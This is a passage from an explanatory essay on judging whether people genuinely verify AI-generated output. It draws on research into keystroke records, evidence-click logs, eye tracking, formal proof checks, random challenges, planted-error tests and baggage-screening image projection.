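A pasted block is easy to see in an edit history, so someone who wants to hide one might retype the text instead. But people type differently when they compose than when they copy. According to *Detecting Cognitive Signatures in Typing Behavior for Non-Intrusive Authorship Verification* (2026), people who are composing tend to pause for one to five seconds before a new sentence or a difficult phrase, and they go back to delete and rewrite whole passages. Someone copying from another window has less reason to do either.

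Programming teachers have some evidence that this difference is useful. *I never knew what Provena did* (Tran, Brown and Price, 2026) surveyed students whose course required Provena, a tool that records every keystroke in a code editor so that instructors can replay how a program was written. Many students thought they could defeat it by typing out an AI's answer by hand. But an earlier analysis of one project in the same course found that most of the students whose work instructors judged highly suspicious had done this. They stood out because they had spent little active time and had written their code almost straight through from top to bottom.

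Finer signals, such as keystroke timing, are weaker. *Privacy-Preserving Proof of Human Authorship via Zero-Knowledge Process Attestation* (2026) notes that retyped text usually passes tests of individual keystroke timing, because a person is typing it. It proposes testing instead whether slow keystrokes tend to follow one another, as they do when people compose. Among 300 writers, the correlation was 0.11. A correlation that weak can be distinguished from chance only over many hundreds of keystrokes, so it would be of little use on a single paragraph. Someone can also paste AI passages between their own paragraphs, and each paste resembles a large but legitimate revision.

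Software can now do the retyping. Xu and Malkin looked for tools that imitate human typing and found none, but by mid-2026 such tools were easy to find. The Chrome store's page for *Auto Typer & Typing Simulator for Google Docs, Slides & Word* describes a free program that enters pasted text one keystroke at a time, with pauses, breaks and typing errors that it then fixes. The page promises "a full Version History". Oman Observer's *Student cheating impossible to detect in an AI era* explains that such programs arose because teachers had begun to check version histories.

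These tools make even the correction from 12% to 2% weaker evidence. A program that can misspell a word and repair it could also type a wrong number and change it. An analyst currently has little reason to do this, because few managers read version histories. If firms began to reward visible corrections, she would have more reason to fake them, and the 2% in the calculation above would have to rise. If it rose to 20%, the ratio would fall from 40 to 4.

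Crude measures are easy to game. Students in the Provena course lost marks if the tool recorded fewer than ten events for a file. The rule was meant to catch technical faults, but a few students described adding spaces or stray characters to reach the minimum. Constantin (2026) argues in *AI cheating tools are winning. Detection isn't the point* that the real fault is in what schools have chosen to measure.

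An analyst could restate a chatbot's 12% figure in her own words without checking it. She would still leave every sign of genuine composition, including long pauses and rewritten sentences, so you could not tell from the record that she hadn't checked the figure, even if nobody could forge that record.

### The cost of being recorded

Keystroke records capture everything a person types while the recorder is running, including abandoned sentences and spelling mistakes. Watkins, in *When Algorithms Watch You Write*, imagines a writer who sticks to short, familiar words so that nobody will see the struggle to spell longer ones. MLA's *What is process tracking and how is it used* (2024) discusses people who dictate or write on a phone, whose work may never pass through the required software. They would look suspicious or leave no record, for reasons unrelated to how carefully they worked.

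The Provena survey suggests that most students would accept being recorded, but many worry about how the recordings will be interpreted. Of the 73 students whose answers Tran and colleagues analysed, 70% would have been happy to keep using the tool if it worked without bugs, and 22% felt pressure from being recorded. Half were concerned that their normal habits might be mistaken for suspicious behaviour. One student feared that getting a program right the first time would look like cheating, while another worried that messy trial and error would.

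These figures may be somewhat too favorable. Fewer than half of the class responded, and one of the three researchers designed Provena. The instructors also did not use the recorder to accuse anyone that term, so students judged it before it had caused any of them trouble.

Defenders say such records protect honest people. One student in the survey valued having a way to answer a false accusation. Mills wants students to control the report. The instructions in her *Trying out Grammarly Authorship Beta* tell them to leave out the full replay, which she considers unnecessary and likely to make some writers self-conscious about their rough drafts. In *Process Tracking Is Not the Answer*, Potkalitsky respects this position but worries that voluntary tracking makes surveillance seem normal. The makers of one such tool, Process Feedback, replied under the essay that the technology is neither good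 nor bad in itself and that their tool starts conversations in many classes. *IRIS* (2026) describes a system that turns keystroke records into a history writers can use to reflect on their own work, with no policing purpose.

The defence is strongest when the person keeps the record and decides what to show. It is weaker when a teacher or employer requires the record, because refusing to share it then looks like an admission of guilt. Tran and colleagues suggest that instructors tell students exactly what the tool records, explain that mess is expected, and treat a flag as a reason to talk with the student.

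An office often needs much less data than a keystroke log. If the manager cares about the growth rate, the analyst can show him the two versions of the sentence that states it and the page of the annual report where she found the 2%, without sharing a record of everything else she did that afternoon.

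## Does opening the right evidence prove that someone verified?

Suppose a log shows that the analyst opened the supplier's annual report at the page that gives revenue growth as 2%, then submitted her briefing with the 12% still in it. The log doesn't show whether she took in the 2% figure. Psychologists studied this problem years before ChatGPT. In experiments on people supervising automated machinery, some participants opened all the evidence against a wrong recommendation and approved it anyway.

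### The control-room experiments

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, had engineering students run a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When a part such as an oxygen valve broke, an automated aid named the fault, and the student had to order a repair or approve the one the aid proposed. Tank levels, gas flows and graphs stayed hidden until the student clicked on them, and then appeared for ten seconds, so the computer could record which evidence each student had opened before ordering the repair.

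The researchers worked out in advance which steps a student needed to take to test each diagnosis. A simple fault required two readings, and a harder one required three or four. The hardest required two readings and two actions that would distinguish between two possible faults. The researchers measured checking as the share of these steps that a student completed between the alarm and the first repair order.

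By the same standard, the analyst needs the supplier's revenue for both this year and last year to test the growth rate. If she looks up only this year's, she scores 50%, but that doesn't give her a 50% chance of catching the error, because she can't calculate growth from one year's revenue.

In an earlier experiment with the same kind of simulation, most people who missed an error had not opened all the evidence they needed to catch it. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), found that 74% of students followed a wrong diagnosis at the end of the session. On earlier faults, those students had opened an average of 49% of the relevant readings, compared with 89% for the students who caught the error. But a fifth of those who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened everything they needed to reject it.

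The students in Manzey and colleagues' first experiment checked far more, completing 93.5% of the necessary steps on average. Forty-two of them used an aid that gave 18 correct diagnoses and then a wrong one. The researchers had warned them that the aid was not perfect and told them to check it. Eighteen of the 42 followed the wrong diagnosis, and 11 of those 18 had opened every necessary reading. The fault was not especially hard to identify, since 13 of the 14 students without an aid got it right.

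The second experiment used only the most automated version of the aid, which carried out the repair itself once the student approved. Of 88 students, 11 followed a wrong diagnosis, and five of the 11 had opened everything.

| Experiment | Students with the aid | Followed the wrong diagnosis | Of those, opened everything necessary | Highest possible likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bahner and colleagues | 23 | 74% | 20% | 5 |
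| Manzey and colleagues, experiment 1 | 42 | 43% | 61% | 1.6 |
| Manzey and colleagues, experiment 2 | 88 | 12.5% | 45% | 2.2 |

The last column gives an upper limit on how strongly a complete set of clicks suggests that a student caught the error. In the first experiment, 61% of the students who missed the error had opened everything. Even if every student who caught it had done the same, a complete set of clicks would be only 1.6 times as likely from a student who caught the error as from one who missed it. An observer who started at even odds and then saw a complete set should put the probability that the student caught the error at no more than 62%.

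Clicks are a better sign of verification when people who miss errors usually haven't opened the evidence, as in Bahner and colleagues' experiment. If the analyst's firm required its staff to open every cited source, a log of opened sources would be a weaker sign of verification, because nearly everyone would open everything.

An incomplete set of clicks is stronger evidence that someone didn't verify in the simulation than it would be in an office. A student could learn the gas flow only by clicking, but the analyst may remember the supplier's revenue or have phoned its finance department.

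### Looking without seeing

In the first experiment, the time spent on each reading distinguished the students who caught the error from those who missed it. While the aid was right, both groups spent about the same time on each reading. When it was wrong, the students who caught the error slowed down, apparently because they had noticed that the readings did not fit the diagnosis, and the others kept to their usual pace.

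Manzey and colleagues suggest that these students kept opening the readings but stopped paying attention to them. Some might instead have noticed the conflict and trusted the aid anyway. To test between these explanations, the researchers ran a second experiment in which they stopped the simulation as soon as a student accepted or rejected the wrong diagnosis. They then asked the student what the aid had diagnosed, which readings the student had opened and how the critical readings compared.

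Of the 11 students who followed the wrong diagnosis, six had not checked it fully. Four had opened everything but could not correctly report what they had seen. Three of these four said the nitrogen flow was normal, as it would have been if the aid were right, when it was much lower. The remaining student knew the evidence conflicted with the diagnosis but could not clearly explain the decision to follow it.

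Only four of the 77 students who caught the error failed the same recall test. Assuming all 77 had also opened everything, the failure rate was 5% among them and 80% among the five who opened everything but missed the error, so those who missed it were about 15 times as likely to fail. But because so few people missed the error after opening everything, half of the eight who failed the test had caught it. Of the 74 who passed, 73 (99%) had caught it, compared with 94% of all 82 who opened everything.

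These figures depend heavily on five people. The 95% interval for four out of five is 28% to over 99%, so the ratio could be anywhere from about 5 to 19, even without allowing for chance in the larger group.

Noticing a contradiction also makes a reading easier to remember, so some of the difference may come from memory rather than attention. A student who saw the low nitrogen flow and then accepted the diagnosis might later have remembered the flow as normal. Recall is also weaker evidence of checking when the output is right, because a student can guess the reading from the diagnosis. Likewise, if the briefing and the annual report both give 2%, the analyst can tell her manager what the report says without opening it.

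People can look at evidence without seeing what it shows, which makes it hard to say whether the analyst verified the growth rate. If she compared the figures attentively but read the wrong row, she tested the claim but made a mistake. If her eyes passed over the page and no figure on it could have changed her mind, she didn't test the claim, though the log would be the same in both cases.

Seeing an error seems to help people stay attentive. In the second experiment, nine of the 44 students who had never seen the aid fail followed the wrong diagnosis, compared with two of the 44 who had already seen it fail once. The students who had seen a failure also completed more of the necessary checks on later correct diagnoses (97% against 92%). All the students used a laboratory simulation for a few hours, so their rates of looking without seeing may not apply to people who have used a chatbot at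 work for years.

### Do people who check more decide better?

In a hiring experiment, people who opened more evidence tended to make better decisions. Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (*Check the box!*, 2023) asked 93 people, mostly psychology students, to choose the best five of ten applicants for each of two jobs. An AI dashboard rated the applicants, but for each job it overrated two who lacked an essential requirement and underrated one whose academic title it did not recognise. The dashboard's front page showed only ratings and a few keywords, so participants had to open the applicants' profiles to find these errors.

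Participants who spent longer on the profiles, clicked more or opened more of their pages chose more of the right applicants. The correlations ranged from 0.28 to 0.49, so each measure accounted for 8% to 24% of the variation in decision quality. The dashboard also had transcripts of chatbot interviews with the applicants, which did not reveal the errors. Checking these was less closely related to good choices, with correlations from 0.12 to 0.23. Where people looked evidently mattered, but the correlations don't establish that checking caused the better choices, because careful people may both check more and choose better.

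The researchers also warned one group that such systems make errors and told them to check all the relevant information. For the first job, this group opened about 15 detailed profile pages on average, compared with eight in a group that received only basic instructions. For the second job, it spent about twice as long on the interview transcripts. Yet both groups chose about the same number of the right applicants. The warned group averaged 4.4 out of 5 for both jobs, while the group with basic instructions averaged 4.1 for the first and 4.5 for the second. Most people were already close to the maximum, which left little room for improvement.

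The warned group rated its own decisions more highly, at 4.3 on a five-point scale against 3.7. Two of the four questions behind that score asked whether people had considered all the information and whether they had accepted the dashboard's ratings unchecked, so the score partly measured how much they thought they had checked. A manager who saw the group's extra clicks and greater confidence might have expected better choices than it made.

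### What eye tracking adds

Eye trackers record where people look on a page, which clicks do not reveal. But people can look straight at something without noticing it. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* describes an experiment without AI in which 24 radiologists searched lung scans for small growths called nodules. The last scan contained a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule. Twenty of the radiologists did not report it, though 12 of them had looked directly at it. The radiologists had no reason to look for a gorilla, whereas the students in Manzey and colleagues' study had opened the readings that should have changed their minds.

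Labelling code as AI-written can change how long people look at it. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) had 32 software practitioners review four short Python files. People had written all of the code, but some passages were labelled as written by an AI tool, and each passage had the label for only some participants. Reviewers looked at labelled code for longer, by up to 60% for more complex passages. The jumps their eyes made between fixations, which tend to be shorter when people read closely, stayed about the same length. Twenty of the 32 said the label had not changed how they judged the code.

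Khojah and colleagues put faults into the files but did not measure whether reviewers found them, so the extra time may not have helped. Other experiments suggest that it could. Khojah and colleagues cite one in which reviewers who looked longer at faulty code found more of the faults. *GazeCopilot* (2025) describes another, by Tang and colleagues, in which programmers who did not know that a language model was involved were more likely to miss flaws in the code's logic.

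Radiologists' eyes also move differently when they have AI advice. In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2025) tracked the eyes of three radiologists reading 180 chest X-rays with and without boxes marking suspected nodules or masses. The radiologists believed that an AI system had drawn the boxes. When a box was in the right place, they spent 4.9 seconds longer on the image and 1.3 seconds longer on the abnormality, and looked over more of the lungs. The researchers describe this as finding fast and verifying thoroughly. However, all three read the images with boxes first and without them at least two weeks later, so practice may have made them faster the second time.

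One of the three radiologists also seems to have relied heavily on the boxes. This radiologist judged two of 12 healthy X-rays correctly when they had a misplaced box, and seven when they had no box. The other two judged 11 and ten correctly with the misplaced boxes, and all 12 without them. The first radiologist was also the fastest, typically spending five seconds on an image with a correct box while the others spent 13 to 15. But even this radiologist typically took slightly longer with correct boxes than without them, so a manager could not have inferred careful checking from the extra time. This is only an illustration, because it covers just three radiologists and 12 images.

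More looking isn't always better either. In a 2025 study of breast screening, *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, Jessie Gommers and colleagues found that radiologists with AI support looked longer at suspicious areas and less at the rest of the breast, and detected cancer more accurately. An observer therefore needs to know where the relevant evidence is before treating a long or wide-ranging search as thorough.

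### When the check tests something else

Someone can pay close attention to a check and still not test the claim. Suppose the analyst asks an AI system for a script that compares the briefing's growth rate with a company database. The script mistakenly looks up the supplier's parent company, which did grow 12%, and reports a match. She reads the result carefully.

*Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (Eigner, Süli and Hollós, 2026) distinguishes the claim a person makes, the artefact a tool runs and the verdict the tool returns. Here, the artefact is the analyst's script and the verdict is "match". A reliable tool returns the right verdict on the artefact, but the artefact may not test the claim. The script's verdict is correct for the parent company, but that is irrelevant to the briefing.

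The same problem occurs in mathematics, even with Lean, a program that checks every step of a formal proof. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* gives the example of a faulty written proof of a true theorem, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The written proof incorrectly factors the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the original expression equals 1. When a user asked ChatGPT to write this argument in Lean, ChatGPT used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the result. The user now has a valid proof of the theorem but could easily mistake it for confirmation of the faulty argument.

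OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof has a subtler mismatch. One lemma in the paper bounds m derivatives of a function using m + 4 derivatives of another function. The closest result in the Lean code needs m + 5, so it is weaker. The Lean code still proves the main theorem, and the mismatch does not show that the paper's lemma is false. But anyone who wants to use that lemma has to check it separately.

Sometimes a check gives the wrong answer because the claim is ambiguous. Eigner and colleagues tested the statement that the largest value of xe⁻ˣ, for x ≥ 0, is 0.37. The exact maximum is 1/e, or about 0.3679, so their system refuted the statement that the maximum is exactly 0.37 and proved that it rounds to 0.37. Only the person making the claim can say which they meant. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* proves that no program can resolve every such ambiguity in mathematical writing.

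Asking another AI system may not expose a mismatch, because it can misread the claim in the same way. Suppose 10% of a draft's figures are wrong, and a second system agrees with every correct figure and 80% of the wrong ones. Its agreement lowers the probability that a figure is wrong only from 10% to about 8%. If it agreed with just 5% of the wrong ones, its agreement would lower the probability to about 0.6%. Eigner and colleagues say that agreement between systems is never evidence that a check fits the claim. That seems too strong, since systems don't share every misreading, but people usually don't know how many they share.

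Eigner and colleagues recommend two ways to find mismatches. One is to state literally what the artefact does and compare that with the claim. The analyst's script compares the briefing's figure with the parent company's growth, but the claim is about the supplier. The other is to change something that ought to affect the result and run the check again. If the analyst changes the supplier's revenue in a copy of the database and the script still reports a match, the script isn't using that revenue.

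Both methods make it more likely that a check could lead to rejection, but we don't know how well they work in practice. Eigner and colleagues ran the tool-checking stage on two short claims and did not measure how often their approach finds mismatches. The same AI system wrote the checks for all of their tools, so it could have repeated the same misreading in each one.

### Can a few well-chosen challenges be enough?

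Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) argue in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* that selected challenges can be enough for a person to know whether a check fits an AI system's argument, even without understanding the whole argument. Their approach comes from interactive proofs in computer science, in which a checker with limited resources questions a far more powerful prover that it does not trust.

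Suppose an AI system writes a conference schedule and claims it has no conflicts. Before asking the system anything, the organiser lists every requirement. Each session must fit the recorded availability of its speakers and room, and overlapping sessions must not share a speaker or room. The organiser then picks a requirement at random, asks the system to point to the relevant entries, and compares them with the records. If Lee gives a keynote from 10:00 to 10:30 and sits on a panel from 10:15 to 10:45, the schedule fails the overlap requirement, whatever the system replies. The organiser doesn't need to know how the system built the schedule.

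If the list has J requirements and at least one is violated, checking one at random misses the problem with probability at most 1 − 1/J. For a briefing with ten claims, one of them wrong, that is 90%. If the analyst kept picking claims at random, with repeats allowed, she would need 29 checks to bring the probability of missing the error below 5%, so she would do better to check all ten.

Random challenges save more work when an error would show up in many of the possible checks. For example, Freivalds' check tests a proposed product of two large matrices (tables of numbers) with much less arithmetic than multiplying them. The checker multiplies both the answer and the original matrices by a random list of zeros and ones, then compares the results. A wrong answer passes one check at most half the time, and five independent checks at most about 3% of the time.

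People make mistakes, so Zhang and colleagues also compared five of these small checks with one full multiplication for the same total effort. With their assumed rates of human error, the five checks would miss a wrong answer at most 3.3% of the time, and the full multiplication at most 6.2% of the time. The small checks would also reject more correct answers, because each is another chance to make a mistake. The comparison depends heavily on numbers that nobody has measured in people. If the full multiplication were only half as mentally demanding as they assumed, it would miss at most about 3.4% of wrong answers. In their simulations, a second language model did the checking, and the answers it accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for only some pairs of models.

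A challenge counts as evidence only if the checker knows how likely it is to expose a false claim, no matter how the AI system responds. A request for clarification doesn't meet this condition. If the analyst asks why revenue grew 12% and the system describes two new contracts, the answer may help her decide what to look up, but it doesn't make the 12% figure more credible.

People who look at the evidence without noticing the error could also undermine the approach. In Manzey and colleagues' first experiment, 11 students opened everything and missed the error, while at most 24 opened everything and caught it, so at least 31% of the complete checks failed. If people did Freivalds' checks incorrectly 31% of the time, and a wrong answer always passed those incorrect checks, it would get past five checks about 12% of the time instead of 3%.

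Even that assumes the same chance of a lapse on every check. Someone who has stopped paying attention may well miss all five errors. Zhang and colleagues' guarantee requires a minimum level of reliability on each check, whatever happened on the earlier ones, so it would not cover that person.

The organiser's list must also include everything the conference needs. Zhang and colleagues' example allows back-to-back sessions. If Lee's sessions are back to back in buildings twenty minutes apart, the schedule can meet every requirement on the list and Lee will still be late for the panel. The organiser can leave the scheduling to the AI system but must know enough about the conference to put travel time on the list.

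## How well do planted errors reveal whether someone checks?

A log may show that the analyst opened the annual report, but it can't show whether anything in the report would have changed her mind. Her manager could test that directly with a planted error, a mistake he puts in the AI system's draft on purpose to see whether she corrects it. For example, if the draft correctly gives the supplier's growth as 2%, he could change the figure to 12% before she receives it.

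Planting errors works as a test because only someone who checks will treat right and wrong outputs differently. Liu and colleagues used this difference when they instructed a chatbot to mislead people, as did Marcoccia and colleagues when they gave people stored answers that were nearly all wrong.

### What a missed error is worth

If verifiers catch 80% of errors and accepters catch none, as with the briefing's seventh claim, an accepter is five times as likely as a verifier to miss any one error. If the manager plants three errors and the analyst misses them all, the manager might multiply the three ratios to get 125, which would raise the probability that the analyst simply accepted the output from 50% to over 99%.

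Multiplying is correct only if the misses are independent, meaning that a verifier who misses one error is no more likely to miss the next. Often they aren't independent, because one cause can produce several misses. For example, the analyst may not know how to read a cash-flow statement, or she may be exhausted that afternoon.

Suppose four-fifths of verifiers catch 95% of errors and the other fifth catch only 20%. The average catch rate is still 80%, and the ratio for one miss is still 5. But about 10% of verifiers would miss all three errors, compared with 0.8% if misses were independent, so the ratio for three misses is about 10 instead of 125. A manager can make misses more independent by planting different kinds of error in different drafts, some weeks apart.

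A catch can be stronger evidence than a miss. In the edit-history example, the correction from 12% to 2% had a ratio of 40. But a catch is evidence about only one claim. Someone who distrusts AI and strikes out every figure would also catch every planted error, so the manager also has to count how often the person rejects correct figures.

### Do people treat right and wrong answers differently?

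*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments, with 1,372 participants in total, who answered seven puzzles in which the first answer that comes to mind is wrong. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Most participants could consult a chatbot on each puzzle. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, at random, with a short justification.

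In Study 1, 238 people had access to the chatbot and consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed its correct answers 92.7% of the time and its wrong answers 79.8% of the time.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how well people tell two kinds of thing apart, combines these two rates into one score called sensitivity. The formula converts each percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, and subtracts one from the other:

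z(0.927) − z(0.798) ≈ 1.45 − 0.83 = 0.62

People who follow right and wrong answers equally often score 0, whether they follow nearly all of them or hardly any. A verifier who approves 95% of correct claims and 20% of wrong ones scores about 2.5. Under the theory's usual assumptions, someone who scores 0.62 (0.63 if the rates are first rounded to 93% and 80%) would pick the right answer about 67% of the time when shown a right and a wrong one side by side, compared with 50% by guessing.

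The score describes the whole group, which may include people who work through every puzzle and people who never do. It also reflects both willingness to check and ability to solve the puzzles, and people without the chatbot solved only 45.8% of them. If a person who works out each answer catches 46% of the errors, one missed error has a ratio of only 1.8, and three have a ratio of about 6 even if the misses are independent.

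Lack of ability can't fully explain the wrong answers, though. On puzzles where the chatbot was set to be wrong, people who had it were right only 31.5% of the time, compared with 45.8% for people without it, even counting puzzles on which they didn't consult it. Access to the chatbot was random, so it must have caused the drop. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people in general relied on wrong answers they could have avoided, but weak evidence about any one person who followed a wrong answer.

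The other two experiments changed the conditions. For wrong answers in Study 3, Shaw and Nave report how often people overrode the chatbot, so the table shows 100% minus those rates. The last column gives the result of the sensitivity formula for each pair of rates.

| Group | Followed right answers | Followed wrong answers | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 92.7% | 79.8% | 0.62 |
| Study 2, no time limit | 80.3% | 74.6% | 0.19 |
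| Study 2, 30 seconds per puzzle | 67.4% | 72.3% | −0.14 |
| Study 3, no bonus or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% | 0.31 |
| Study 3, bonus and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% | 1.22 |

The difference between the two Study 2 groups could be due to chance (p = .10), so the negative score doesn't mean that hurried people prefer wrong answers. The effect in Study 3 is much clearer. People in the bonus group earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and were told immediately whether they were right. They overrode wrong answers 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% in the other group. They received both the money and the feedback, so we can't tell how much each contributed. The feedback alone would have taught them that the chatbot made mistakes.

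Across all three experiments, people who consulted the chatbot when it was wrong followed it 73.2% of the time. They overrode it and answered correctly 19.7% of the time, and incorrectly 7.1% of the time. Shaw and Nave call following the wrong answer "cognitive surrender", which means adopting an answer with minimal scrutiny. But the 73.2% must include some people who worked through the puzzle and made the same tempting mistake.

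### Accepting a flaw, describing it and claiming to have seen it

A manager can score a planted error in several ways, which don't always give the same result. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues compared three of them in *Is That Clear?* (2026). They asked 180 people to make three everyday decisions each, such as choosing a smart lock, with an AI assistant's help. Each person received one sound recommendation and two that broke a stated requirement. For example, the brief said the lock had to be working within a week, and the assistant recommended one that would take two weeks to arrive. Anyone could catch the error by comparing the recommendation with the brief, which stayed on the screen.

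Participants marked any paragraphs they wanted changed and wrote what they would ask the assistant. At the end, the researchers explained each planted error and asked participants whether they had noticed it.

| What people later said about the error | Flawed recommendations | Had accepted the flawed paragraph | Had described the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticed it | 162 | 24% | 72% |
| Suspected something | 84 | 90% | 1% |
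| Did not notice it | 114 | 92% | 4% |

People later claimed to have noticed 45% of the errors but had described only about 34% at the time. Some may have seen an error but not cared enough to mention it, since nobody was going to install the lock. Others may have heard the explanation and convinced themselves that they had noticed the error. The table implies that people claimed to have noticed about 95% of the errors they had described and 19% of those they had not, so a later claim is about five times as likely when the person had described the error.

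A written description is the best evidence of the three that someone caught the error, because it is hard to name a specific conflict by accident. Whether they accepted the paragraph is more ambiguous. People also asked for changes to sound paragraphs, often because they preferred another option, so a request to change the flawed paragraph doesn't necessarily mean they saw the flaw.

The study mainly tested what happens when an assistant asks about the user's preferences before answering. Half of the participants answered two such questions for each decision, such as whether they would install the lock themselves. They then spent an average of 55 seconds reading the recommendation, compared with 81 seconds for those who weren't asked. They also accepted more of both the flawed paragraphs (66% against 57%) and the sound ones (88% against 81%).

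Sensitivity scores were almost the same with the questions (about 0.76) and without them (about 0.70), so the questions don't seem to have made people less able to tell flawed paragraphs from sound ones. People seem to have become more willing to accept everything, perhaps partly because the sound paragraphs now suited them better. A manager who looked only at the flawed paragraphs might think the questions had made people worse at spotting errors, though the difference in acceptance of those paragraphs was not statistically significant.

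There is better evidence that answering a question makes people less likely to notice errors on that topic. Among people who answered the assistant's questions, 23% described an error when it was on a topic they had been asked about, compared with 37% when it was on another topic. Zheng and colleagues suggest that answering a question may make people feel the matter is settled. People may also miss the error because the paragraph follows the preference they have just expressed. If an assistant asks the analyst whether to present growth by year or by quarter, she may look less closely at the growth rate.

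### Which errors can a careful person find?

Before the main experiment, Zheng and colleagues tested two kinds of error on 21 people. Six spotted a recommendation that broke a requirement in the brief, but only one spotted a factual error that contradicted a linked source. The researchers left factual errors out of the main experiment because so few people found them.

The analyst's 12% is a factual error of this kind. If careful people almost never catch a particular error, missing it is almost no evidence that someone was careless. Missing an error that 5% of verifiers catch gives a ratio of only 1.05, compared with 20 for an error that 95% catch. Before using a planted error as a test, a manager should give the draft to a few people told to check every claim and see how many find it.

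People may also spot a planted error by its style, without reading the source. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked people to judge facts that an AI system had extracted from science articles, and about 30% of these facts were wrong. To produce the errors, they told the same model to give plausible but incorrect answers, then edited these to match the correct answers in format and level of detail.

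Participants had either the full article, three relevant passages from it, or an AI-written explanation of the answer. Those with the explanation were less likely to detect errors. The explanation came from the same kind of system as the answer, so someone could read it carefully without consulting an independent source.

### Doctors and AI-drafted messages

A missed error is better evidence that a person didn't check if they clearly knew enough to catch it. In a 2025 study by Biro and colleagues in *npj Digital Medicine*, 20 practising primary care doctors reviewed AI-drafted replies to 18 fictitious patient messages. Four of the drafts contained serious errors. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, one had a misspelled drug name and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third did not flag urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The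 fourth misidentified a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

On average, the 20 doctors in PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* missed two-thirds of the four errors planted in AI-generated drafts. At least 13 missed any given error, and only one doctor corrected all four. Afterwards, 90% said they trusted the drafts and 75% said the drafts were safe to use.

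Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent each flawed draft without edits. At least 65% missed each error, so at least a fifth must have edited the draft but left the error in. A manager who saw those edits might have believed that the doctors had checked the medical advice.

The four errors test different things. A doctor who reads closely might catch the misspelled drug name, but catching the error in the vaccination advice also requires up-to-date knowledge. The drafts about the blood clot and the sick child each left out an urgent diagnosis. *For the record*, a review of software that drafts clinical notes, points out that omissions may be especially hard to find because the reader has to notice what is missing. A doctor could confirm everything the sick child's draft said about stomach bugs and still not notice that it left out diabetes.

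All the doctors worked from AI drafts, so the study does not show how often they would have made these mistakes without AI. Review can still be useful. *For the record* cites research in which human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%.

### Why experimenters ask for an answer first

A tester can find out whether someone could have avoided an error by asking for their own answer before showing them the AI's. Suppose the analyst first says revenue grew 2%, then sees 12% in the AI's draft and changes her answer to 12%. Her manager knows she had the right figure and gave it up. Without her first answer, he could not tell her apart from someone who had believed it was 12% all along.

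Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of the 22 experiments they reviewed used this kind of design, which makes several measures possible. Schemmer and colleagues introduced the two main measures in 2023. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) explains both, and *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) uses them alongside two simpler ones.

Suppose the analyst answers 100 questions. The AI is right on 80 of them, and her first answer is wrong on 30 of those 80. On the 20 questions the AI gets wrong, she is right on 10 and makes the same mistake as the AI on the other 10.

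| Measure | Cases that count | What it measures | The analyst's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative AI reliance | Her first answer is wrong and the AI is right | How often she changes to the right answer | 24 of 30, or 80% |
| Relative self-reliance | Her first answer is right and the AI is wrong | How often she keeps the right answer | 4 of 10, or 40% |
| Switch fraction | Her first answer differs from the AI's | How often she changes to the AI's answer | 30 of 40, or 75% |
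| Accuracy after disagreement | Her first answer differs from the AI's | How often her final answer is right | 28 of 40, or 70% |

Relative self-reliance is in effect a planted-error test that counts only the AI's errors on questions the person has just answered correctly herself, though she may have guessed. A good checker scores well on both this measure and relative AI reliance. Someone who accepted every AI answer would score 100% on relative AI reliance and 0% on relative self-reliance, and someone who ignored the AI would score the reverse.

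An overall score can improve even when people get no better at rejecting wrong advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to an AI system's advice raised the overall rate of appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. Yet participants overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference well within chance. The explanations made people follow the advice somewhat more often, but there was no sign that they helped people tell good advice from bad.

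The usual labels can also contradict each other. In the example, 16 of the analyst's 22 wrong answers repeat the AI's mistakes, which looks like overreliance. But she would have made only 20 mistakes by copying the AI every time, which suggests she relied on it too little. Guo and colleagues resolve such contradictions by separating how often people follow the AI from whether they follow it at the right times. They call the performance lost by following it too often or too rarely "reliance loss", and the performance lost by following it at the wrong times "discrimination loss".

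The analyst and the AI disagreed 40 times. The AI was right in 30 of those cases, and she followed it in 30, though not always the same ones. If she had enough information to tell which answers were right, she followed the AI as often as she should have, and all 12 of her mistakes came from misjudging which answers to follow. Better checking would help her, but a general warning to trust AI less would not.

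Asking for an answer first makes people think about the question before the advice arrives. Raees and Papangelis list "cognitive forcing", which covers designs that make people stop and think, among the methods that improved reliance, so these experiments may show more checking than ordinary work would. Asking first also suits single questions better than whole documents. The manager can ask the analyst for the supplier's growth rate in advance, but he can't ask for her view on every claim an AI might later put into a briefing.

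### False images in airport baggage screening

Airports routinely use planted errors. Software known as threat image projection adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the picture of a passenger's bag. Screeners get no warning and press a button when they see something suspicious. After each planted image, the software reveals that it was fake and whether the screener caught it. Supervisors can use the results to see who needs training and which kinds of weapon people miss.

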